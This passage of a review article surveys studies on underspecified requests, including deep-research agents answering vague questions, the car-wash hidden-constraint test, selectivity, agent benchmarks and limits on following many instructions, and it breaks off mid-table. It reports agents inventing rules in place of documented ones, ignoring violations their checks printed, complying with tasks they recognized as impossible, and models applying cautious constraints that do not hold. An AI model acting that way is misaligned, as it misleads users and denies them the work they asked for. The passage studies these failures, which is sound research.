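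In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information that the first lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (a limit such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison. Some lacked more than one of these.

The participants shared only conversations in which their first attempt had failed, so these numbers do not show that 87% of research questions are underspecified. Some participants may also have discovered what they wanted only by reading the first report.

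Wen and colleagues then used these categories to turn complete questions from three benchmarks into underspecified ones. GPT-5.4 mini removed the scope or the preferences, replaced technical terms with everyday words ("pain relievers" for "non-aspirin NSAIDs"), or did all of these at once. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand. To test the procedure further, they applied it to the participants' final questions and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the results from the participants' real first attempts. GPT-4o was right 58% and 54% of the time in two runs, little better than guessing.

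Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same tools as DR Tulu. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored how well each report covered the requirements in the complete question. These are the average scores on the largest benchmark, ResearchQA, where 1 is full coverage.

| Agent | Complete question | Without preferences | Without scope | With generic terms | Without all three |
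|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |

Removing everything lowered the agents' scores by 60% to 65% on this benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. Removing the scope lowered scores significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, as did using generic terms, while removing preferences did so in only four. Wen and colleagues conclude that users should concentrate on scope and terminology. That seems reasonable for scientific questions, but the evidence that preferences matter less is limited. Only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions contained any preferences, and a coverage score may not reflect whether a user got the table or shorter answer they wanted.

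One question asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another question, "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", but the agent still discussed the right materials, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

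Wen and colleagues also claim that agents with stronger research skills are more sensitive to missing information, since those with higher scores on complete questions generally lost more points. Their figures only weakly support this, because an agent that starts higher has more points to lose, and on ScholarQA-Bench the agent with the best initial score, GPT-5.4, lost the fewest.

### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

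Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, to check whether reports that miss the user's question also look unreliable. Precision did not change significantly for either model when they removed all three kinds of information. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4.

They describe this as no increase in hallucination, but they tested only two agents on two benchmarks and did not measure claims without a citation. DR Tulu's precision was also poor even when the question was complete, with about half of its cited documents failing to support the claim. Still, someone who checked the citations in an agent's report would not discover that the agent had answered a different question.

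The agents' searches changed more visibly. When questions lacked all three kinds of information, the agents switched between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed a search less often. They also retrieved more documents they had not seen before. None of the three agents used more of the words from those documents in later searches, and two used fewer.

To find out what guided the searches instead, the researchers traced each search word to the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. After they deleted details from the question, fewer words came from it and more came from none of these sources. Wen and colleagues interpret the untraceable words as a sign that the agents relied on knowledge from training. This is plausible, but the deletions cause some of the shift even when the searches stay the same. If an agent searches for "tonsillectomy" with both versions of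 the question, the word becomes untraceable once the researchers delete it from the question.

On ResearchQA questions that lacked all three kinds of information, 74% of GPT-5.4's runs, 87% of DR Tulu's and 93% of Tongyi's showed no sign of recognizing that anything was missing. Across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13% to 18% of its runs on such questions, while the other two agents did so in at most 2%. The benchmark also made a difference, with DR Tulu stating an assumption in 51% of runs on DeepResearch Bench but only 13% on ResearchQA.

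In three of the four kinds of rewrite, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more of their score than runs in which it noticed nothing. Agents probably notice the larger gaps, and those questions would be harder to answer well anyway, so the difference doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation and suggest that asking for clarification might be better. Their comparison leaves out the runs in which agents asked, so it can't show whether asking is better.

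### How the kind of task changes the damage

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered short factual prompts with and without the thing the prompt referred to. Without it, the share of correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%, but the share of wrong answers changed little, from 38.5% to 34.5%. Requests for clarification and refusals made up the difference, accounting for 33.7% of responses to the incomplete prompts. These models detected missing information more often than the research agents did, perhaps because a question with no subject is obviously incomplete.

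When a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. The 20 improvements are a reason to run each version on many questions, because a single pair of answers can suggest the opposite of the overall effect.

In AM-Bench, missing constraints barely affected whether agents finished the work, but when Huang, Li and colleagues made the goal unclear or removed it, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often. Gaps in context, such as uncertainty about which data source to use, led agents to consume about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run without succeeding more often. For all three kinds of gap, leaving information out did more harm than wording it ambiguously.

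Removal experiments show cause and effect well because the two requests differ only in the information the researchers removed. But the score measures how far an output is from one particular complete request. Someone who asks about inhaled tranexamic acid without mentioning an operation may want a general overview, and might be better served by DR Tulu's second report. The experiments also can't show how much people omit in practice, since the researchers decide what to remove.

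### Restoring information to real questions

The opposite approach starts with incomplete questions and fills in what is missing. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had one model do this for the benchmark questions that their classifier had labelled underspecified. Another model then answered both versions of each question. The table shows the F1 scores before and after the rewrite. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the accepted one.

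| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

The exception is Gemini on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that usually contain enough information. Even there, answers to the rewritten questions scored higher when a model judged whether they were correct (87.6% compared with 84.3%).

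These gains are an upper bound, as Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle acknowledge, because the rewriting model could see the accepted answer. For example, one original question was "Who is the richest club in the championship?", and the accepted answer was Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is sensible if "championship" means the second division of English football. A rewriting model that can see the answer can choose the league, the year and the meaning of "richest" to fit it, and can also add hints. The researchers found that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a question can hint at Manchester City without using any word of the name.

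As a control, the researchers could have rewritten questions that were already complete, while looking at the answers, and measured how much scores on them rose. Any rise would estimate the effect of the hints. Without this control, there is no way to tell how much of the 20-point gain on Natural Questions came from restoring what the user had left out.

Some rewrites also correct mistakes in the question. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride." The only accepted answer is Mendelssohn, although "Here Comes The Bride" refers to a chorus by Wagner. Gemini answered Wagner. A rewrite that leads to Mendelssohn fixes this error, but the original question wasn't missing a requirement.

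### Questions that rely on a picture

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) studied 653 questions that people had posted with images on Korean websites. A typical one was "How do I remove this?", posted with a photograph of a ceiling fitting. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, rewrote each question to include the missing details, and three people checked the rewritten questions. A judge model then scored answers against a checklist of one to five points.

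All six models that answered both versions scored higher on the rewritten questions, by 7.8 to 21.7 points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. The researchers suggest that small models are worse at working out the context from an image. But in a trial with 100 English questions, the gains were only 3.2 to 6.6 points and GPT-5 Nano improved the least, so the larger gains for small models may be specific to Korean or to the first set of questions.

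The rewriter was instructed to put visual information from the image into the text. One user asked whether there were more besides "those 3 baby dragons", and the new version names the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who sets the quest. The user had supplied that context in the screenshot, and a model that recognized the game would not have needed it in words. The gain from rewriting therefore comes both from filling in missing information and from making up for poor image recognition. The questions were also unusually hard, because Choi and colleagues had discarded those that three older models could answer well.

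Choi and colleagues also tested whether web search could make up for an unclear question. GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions with search and 57.6% on the rewritten ones without it, and they conclude that retrieval cannot compensate for what users leave unsaid. However, the rewritten questions already contained information from web searches, which weakens the comparison. GPT-5.1 had used search to write them, and human reviewers had corrected some of them with further searches.

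## Constraints the goal implies but the request does not state

A model can infer some unstated requirements from the user's goal, so it doesn't need to ask about them. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes the best-known example. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. But the user wanted a clean car, and the car had to be at the car wash to be cleaned, so the user needed to drive, however short the distance. A model can't deduce preferences this way, such as which car wash the user would like to use.

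The question spread quickly, and Wunderlich used the gateway of his company, Opper, to give 53 models a forced choice between walking and driving (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). According to the tester's own summary, felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, only 11 models chose driving on a single run, and only 5 did so consistently over ten runs. Opper also gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving, which suggests that the question is easy but not trivial, at least for people answering an online poll.

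Jo connects the car-wash question to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while working on programs that reason with logical statements about actions. Such a program needs a statement that walking changes a person's location. It also has to represent that walking doesn't move the car, change the colour of the house, or affect almost anything else. The frame problem is how to do this without writing a separate statement for each fact an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the broader puzzle of how a reasoner picks out the few relevant facts from the many it could consider. The car-wash question involves both problems, since the answer depends on one unchanged fact that nobody mentioned. Language models don't seem to lack that fact. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected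 95% of its wrong answers. The follow-up nearly gives the answer away, but the result suggests that the model had the fact and had not used it.

### A short distance outweighs the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the goal each contribute to the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because these reveal the exact probability of each possible next word. After each question they added a cue for the final answer and computed

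s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more likely than "drive". A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely.

Each model answered questions about three errands (a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away), with each errand phrased six ways. Six of the models preferred driving on 9 of their combined 108 prompts. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred it on 16 of its 18.

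The answer key for the tyre shop errand is questionable. The user has a flat tyre, and Li and colleagues count driving as correct, although elsewhere in the paper they list driving on a flat tyre as a violated precondition. Excluding this errand makes the contrast stronger, with the six models right on 3 of 72 prompts and GPT-OSS-120B right on 12 of 12.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model let the goal decide, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores followed the coffee-shop scores at a lower level:

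s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ, a negative number, is the average effect of the constraint. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, δ was −2.9. At 10 metres, the model scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It still favoured walking to a car wash one kilometre away and switched to driving at two kilometres, compared with five for coffee. The need for the car made driving more likely, but not by enough to outweigh a short distance.

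Across all seven models and three errands, the two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80. This is limited evidence, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be strongly correlated. A falling curve would also not be a fault in itself, since a long distance is another good reason to drive. The six models' car-wash curves are better evidence, because they start above zero and cross it only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

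GPT-OSS-120B's curve starts below zero and falls in the same way. Li and colleagues attribute its correct answers to a weak preference for walking to any destination, as it scored only 0.9 for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. A wider test supports their explanation. On other questions where an object has to be at the destination, the model was right only 31.7% of the time, the second-worst result of 14 models.

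The researchers read the probabilities before the models wrote anything, so the scores measure immediate answers, not what the models would conclude after working through the problem.

### The constraints that models still miss

For the wider test, Li and colleagues wrote 142 questions with a hidden constraint and let 14 models answer freely. A judge model graded the answers.

| What the user leaves unsaid | Example | Correct answers |
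|---|---|---|
| Something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The means cannot do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition is violated | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place does not offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| A step or opening time stands in the way | A shop that has closed | 81.7% |

The models' problem is therefore much narrower than a general inability to recognize implied constraints. Their accuracy also depends on how tempting the misleading detail is. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the researchers weakened that detail, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres to two miles away.

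Several newer models rarely or never make the car-wash mistake. In July 2026, Li and colleagues gave ten models a second set of questions, including 16 of the car-wash type. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 16 correctly every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right in 96% of their answers, and GPT-5.4 was right in 47%. On a question about whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving 46% of the time on average. The February 2026 results therefore no longer describe the best models, but progress has been uneven. Models released since the July test may score higher.

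The original question has also become a poor test because models can now find the answer online. In a poll by Opper, the search-based model Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and cited articles about the car-wash test. A new example from a developer's own application would be a better check for this weakness.

### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, use the term salience bias for the tendency to work with prominent but irrelevant details and overlook what the task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions, each about a task that cannot succeed. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The questions include quantities, prices or times that could lead a model to calculate an answer. A model passes only if it identifies that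 the task is impossible and does not offer a plan that ignores this.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Scores fell as questions included more irrelevant figures, which fits Li and colleagues' finding about tempting details.

These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model failed and rewrote those it handled too easily. This selection may have a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on SaliTrap but made no mistakes on the 100 hidden-constraint questions in Li and colleagues' second set, which the researchers chose without looking at any model's answers. The tasks also differ, since SaliTrap requires the model to reject the request, while Li and colleagues only asked it to pick the better of two options.

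Some models recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the trap, but they calculated this figure only from failed answers. The model also recognized the trap in the 27.1% of answers that passed, and including those lowers the share to roughly 60%, which is still high.

The researchers conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but that the way a question presents the task suppresses it. To test this, they took answers in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway, and asked again without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. This is good evidence for those cases, but the models had already shown that they knew about the problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers in which a model never mentioned it.

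### Constraints that do not apply

A model can also choose driving for a bad reason. If it has learned that driving is the safe answer to any question about walking or driving, it will pass the car-wash test, but it will also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li and colleagues point out that a test containing only questions with a hidden constraint can't distinguish this model from one that chooses driving because the car has to be at the car wash.

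Their second set of questions, CORE-100, therefore contains 100 pairs. Each pair consists of two versions of a question that differ by a few words, and the change removes the constraint. For example, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them preferred one action in the first version and the opposite in the second. Each model answered every version seven times.

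Let p_A be the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies, and p_R the share that still respect it after the edit has removed it. The researchers define selectivity as

S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0, even though it gets every question with a constraint right.

| | Respects the constraint when it applies (p_A) | Respects it when it does not apply (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
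|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the questions with a constraint but came fourth in selectivity. In 19 of the 100 pairs, its usual answer was the cautious one in both versions.

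The human figures are probably too favourable, because they come from the same ratings used to select the pairs. The two errors also have different consequences. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to get their car washed has to go back for the car. A developer may reasonably accept some excess caution, but must measure it first to do so deliberately.

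The validators from the last section can miss this error. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply, so a travel assistant that added visa advice to every domestic trip would still have met that requirement. Li and colleagues found the opposite fault when they gave a GPT-5.4 judge the same description of the constraint for both versions of each question. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the constraint was absent. It made no mistakes on the same answers when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

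### Prompts that help, and where they stop helping

The simplest remedy is to state the constraint, though this works only when somebody has already thought of it. Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" to their questions and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's fabric. Stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. Other models gained at most 7 points because they missed fewer constraints without the clause.

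A more general remedy is to make the model state the goal before it answers. Jo tested STAR (situation, task, action, result), a structure people use to prepare for job interviews. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose driving, the correct answer, in 20 trials. With a ten-line system prompt that included STAR, it chose driving in 17 of 20. With facts about the user, including that her Honda was in the driveway, but without STAR, it chose driving in only 6 of 20.

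How the model fills in the line for the task seems to determine whether it answers correctly. In all 17 correct answers, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it had described it as getting the person there.

A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up run. Jo then used the same structure inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

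Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics", which made it answer before reasoning. In one response, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps and ended by recommending driving. A language model writes its text in order, so later reasoning can't change an answer it has already written.

These are small studies by the maker of InterviewMate, using one question and one family of models. The second study didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model might have scored 100% anyway. Jo also didn't retest the prompt without the instruction to lead with specifics. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words, and either instruction could have contributed to the failures. Long prompts can also weaken individual instructions for other reasons. Still,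 the study shows that developers should test a remedy inside the prompt they will run.

Li and colleagues tried three similar remedies on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the conditions for success or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of remedy and model reliably improved selectivity, by 4 percentage points. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions with a constraint almost unchanged, so it hardly helped with questions of the car-wash type, where all the model's misses had been. It also made GPT-5.4 apply constraints that were absent 5 points more often.

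This seems to contradict Jo's first result. Part of the reason may be that CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the response, the same order Jo blames for the failures in InterviewMate. A model that doesn't reason privately beforehand would have to choose before it could list any conditions. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a reliable improvement, does reason before it responds. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

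Wu and colleagues report much larger gains from a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible. But every SaliTrap question describes an impossible task, so a model that had become more likely to call any task impossible would also improve. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in DeepSeek R1. When they told it to imagine that the main resource in the question was unavailable, it applied constraints that were not there 31 points more often, while its accuracy on real ones hardly changed. A remedy therefore needs testing on requests both with and without the constraint.

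### Agents and limits that nobody mentions

Implied constraints matter for agents too, since some of their actions can't be undone. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) argue that existing agent benchmarks test whether agents follow explicit instructions and overlook what users leave unsaid. To fill this gap, they built 205 scenarios based on actions available on an iPhone. A user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space, without telling it to spare files that have no backup. Another might ask it to send a new vendor a project's email thread that contains internal comments about pricing. Other scenarios concern accessibility, such as setting up a video call for someone with impaired vision, or goals that depend on the situation.

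Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone in each scenario, following a file that lists the apps, their state, the actions they allow and some hidden rules. The agent sees the request and the available apps but not the rules, and has up to 50 steps to explore and act. A judge model then checks several criteria, such as whether the agent looked up the backup status before deleting anything. The agent passes only if it meets them all.

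GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. As with SaliTrap, the result does not show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers revised scenarios until a model failed and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The models also date from early 2026 or before.

The scenarios also vary in how clearly the goal implies the constraint. Hardly anyone would want an agent to destroy the only copy of their current work. But in one example, a user turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, and the agent may need to let emergency contacts through. Some users would welcome that, but others would want silence. Two reviewers had to agree with the author that each expectation was widely shared, which is a useful but small check.

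More recent evidence comes from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, customers' payments keep timing out at an online shop, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries them. The request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. Asking the owner would not help, because the owner doesn't know this, but the agent can find out by reading the logs.

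The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that the agent can discover in the project. The user's first instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks and never more than two. When given complete instructions for the same tasks, the eight leading models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of them. With partial instructions, their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower.

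Some of this drop comes from the strict scoring, in which one missed requirement fails the whole task. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 75.0% to 21.9%, but the share of individual requirements it met fell only from 92.2% to 68.8%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share fell from 88.8% to 48.8%. Even by this measure, these models missed many requirements that they could meet when the requirements were stated.

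When Liu and colleagues told the agents to treat the user's words as the complete specification, the share of requirements met on the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points lower than when the agents were told to treat those words as evidence and inspect the project. Making agents write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

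The researchers also read 100 failed runs. In 21, the agent ran a check that printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule the project documented with one it made up, and kept following the made-up rule in later attempts.

Liu and colleagues analysed 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents and found that the first instruction lacked necessary requirements in 56 of them. They judged that 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred from the project. They had seen the later messages when they made this judgment, so an agent at the start of the conversation might have inferred fewer.

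Both agent benchmarks reward finding hidden constraints, but neither repeats its tasks with the constraint removed. An agent that checked backups and asked for confirmation before every deletion could do well on the deletion scenario and still be tiresome to use. A tester could add a second version in which every old document has a verified backup and the user has already approved the list. That version would show whether an agent still refuses to delete anything, which is a different fault from deleting the only copy.

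## Choosing which requirements to put in the prompt

Adding every requirement that a model misses to the prompt can make the model less reliable at following the stated requirements. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the 20 requirements for each task. When a prompt stated only one, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 79.7%. The health and lesson tasks showed a similar fall, from 95.0% to 78.5%.

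A model can meet requirements 85% of the time on average and still violate at least one in nearly every answer. If it meets each of 19 requirements 85% of the time, independently of the others, only about 5% of its answers (0.85^19) meet all of them.

The losses were also uneven across requirements. Between the shortest and longest prompts, 37.5% of them lost more than five points. Llama's rate of saying whether transport was seasonal or subject to availability fell by 63.9 points, and GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples in code explanations fell by 81.3.

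### Conflict and neglect

A long list of requirements can fail because some of them conflict, or because the model misses some that it could have met. The developer has to resolve a conflict by rewording or dropping a requirement, but a shorter list or a stronger model may be enough to prevent such misses.

Yang and colleagues found that in 11.4% of pairs, adding one requirement to the prompt lowered the satisfaction rate of the other by more than five percentage points. For example, when models also had to describe error handling or dependencies, the rate at which they kept a code explanation accessible to beginners fell by up to 41.1 points. The requirements are compatible, but each technical detail makes the explanation harder for a beginner to follow. Some of the 11.4% may be false positives, because under the rotation a drop caused by one requirement can be attributed to its neighbour.

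The researchers found no obvious conflict behind the losses for transport and analogies, and attribute them to the models' limited ability to follow instructions. This is plausible for transport, but the code task also has a 500-word limit, so an analogy competes for space with the rest of the required content. Testing requirements in pairs would miss a conflict that arises only when the list is long.

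Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, distinguish hard conflicts, where no output can satisfy both instructions, from soft conflicts, where satisfying both is possible but difficult, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They designed their test to exclude hard conflicts, yet the share of instructions that Llama 3.3 70B followed fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten. To measure soft conflict, they gave the model two of the instructions at a time and counted the responses that broke at least one. Prompts whose pairs failed more often also had lower overall success rates, but this correlation weakened from −0.79 with two instructions to −0.37 with ten. Elder and colleagues conclude that conflict explains part of the decline and that the number of instructions probably has a separate effect.

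Their score counts failures on instructions that are difficult in isolation as well as failures caused by conflict. A model that follows each of two unrelated instructions 88% of the time will break at least one in 1 − 0.88², or 23%, of its responses. The published scores work out to 22% to 24% per pair at every prompt length. Measuring how much of this is conflict would require a baseline for each instruction alone.

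*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) offers better evidence of neglect because its task rules out conflict between requirements. GPT-4o mini received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. No rule affected any other, and a program computed the only correct output. The model still made more mistakes as the list grew. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules at a success rate of 95%, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. The paper tested one small model from 2024, so these numbers won't carry over to other models.

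Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints and found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.067. Most of this correlation came from features that constraints shared. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the count. Vasileva concludes that no selection or arrangement of constraints would prevent compliance from declining as more are added. However, the program that built the prompts had already rejected incompatible combinations, including about 98% of those with 12 constraints. A developer's own list has not been filtered this way, so removing conflicts from it may help a good deal.

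Developers often introduce conflicts one line at a time. The InterviewMate prompt, in which an instruction to lead with specifics undermined step-by-step reasoning, had grown over months, and Jo considers each addition reasonable on its own. To diagnose why a requirement fails in a long prompt, a developer can test it alone, then with each requirement suspected of conflicting with it, and then with a similar number of unrelated requirements. If it fails only alongside one particular requirement, the two conflict. If it fails in any long list, the model is either overlooking it or lacks the space to satisfy it, and relaxing the length limit can help distinguish the two.

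### Has the limit moved?

Yang and colleagues ran their test on models from 2024. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on how much has changed since then.

The most encouraging result comes from IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain a given list of words. In the original study, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 words. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools, repeated the test in May 2026 and described the results in an informal post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000.

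In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules. Most rules required or banned a word, but five fixed rules set requirements such as the number of words and paragraphs. Vasileva used more demanding constraints, such as writing an essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs without the letter "e". Programs checked the answers in both studies.

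| Study | Model | Number of instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IFScale | Best of 20 models from 2025 | 500 words | 68% of the words included |
| Arize | GPT-5.5 | 5,000 words | About 99% of the words included |
| Eliav | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 rules | 93.8% of answers met every rule |
| Eliav | Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 rules | 23.8% of answers met every rule |
| Eliav | Best of five models | 80 rules | 1.9% of answers met every rule |
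| Vasileva | GPT-5.5 | 7 constraints | Fewer than half of answers met every constraint |

Differences in scoring explain much of the disagreement. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words is missing about 50, so it would fail Eliav's test. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% rate of perfect answers with 40 rules corresponds to a 96.5% success rate on each rule. The same calculation gives 99.4% per rule with 10 rules and 98.6% with 20. Adding rules therefore creates more chances to fail and also seems to make failure on each rule more likely.

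The kind of instruction also matters. A model can put a required word anywhere in a report and add text to fit it in, whereas a banned letter restricts every word and a paragraph count restricts the whole text. Even GPT-5.5, which came first in Vasileva's test, met individual constraints only 79.8% of the time overall. When given three or fewer constraints, 12 of the 15 models gave perfect answers less than half the time.

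So models can now follow far more requirements at once when each only asks them to include something, though the main evidence is a company's blog post based on few runs (92 calls for GPT-5.5, including those on shorter lists). The limit remains low for constraints that shape the whole output. Most of Yang and colleagues' requirements concern content, such as mentioning visas, and are closer to inclusion, so current models would probably lose fewer points on the full list than GPT-4o did. Nobody seems to have tested this.

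Real prompts for agents contain both kinds of instruction. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark drawn from agent applications, average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these prompts.

A developer who measures this limit with a model as the judge may overestimate it. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) combined up to ten compatible instructions. With ten, GPT-4o as judge passed 65.7% of answers as fully compliant, while a program passed only 21.3%.

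Changing the format or position of a long list of rules does not reliably get models to follow more of them. Eliav wrote the same rules as Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was consistently best. Moving a list of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points but lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7.

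Correcting answers afterwards brings modest gains. Elder and colleagues had Llama rewrite each answer five times and a judge model pick the best version, which raised the success rate with ten instructions from 66% to 70%. When programs picked the best version instead, the rate reached 75%. Vasileva found that planning before writing made no difference, and that self-correction or five attempts let models handle only one or two more constraints.

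### Treating each requirement as a switch

If stating a requirement can harm others, and the model meets some requirements anyway, it may be better to state only part of the list. Yang and colleagues treat each requirement as a switch, with r_i = 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it does not. A list of 20 then gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible prompts. The score of a prompt r is

f(r) = (s_1(r) + s_2(r) + … + s_20(r)) / 20

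where s_i(r) is the satisfaction rate of requirement i under that prompt. The sum includes every requirement, whether or not the prompt states it. A prompt therefore gains nothing by leaving out a difficult requirement, unless the model meets it by default or the omission helps with others.

An invented example with three requirements, A, B and C, shows the trade-off. The model meets A 99% of the time whether or not the prompt states it. Stating B raises the rate at which the model meets it from 30% to 97%, and stating C raises its rate from 85% to 95%. Each requirement stated also lowers the rate for each of the others by three percentage points.

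| Stated | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
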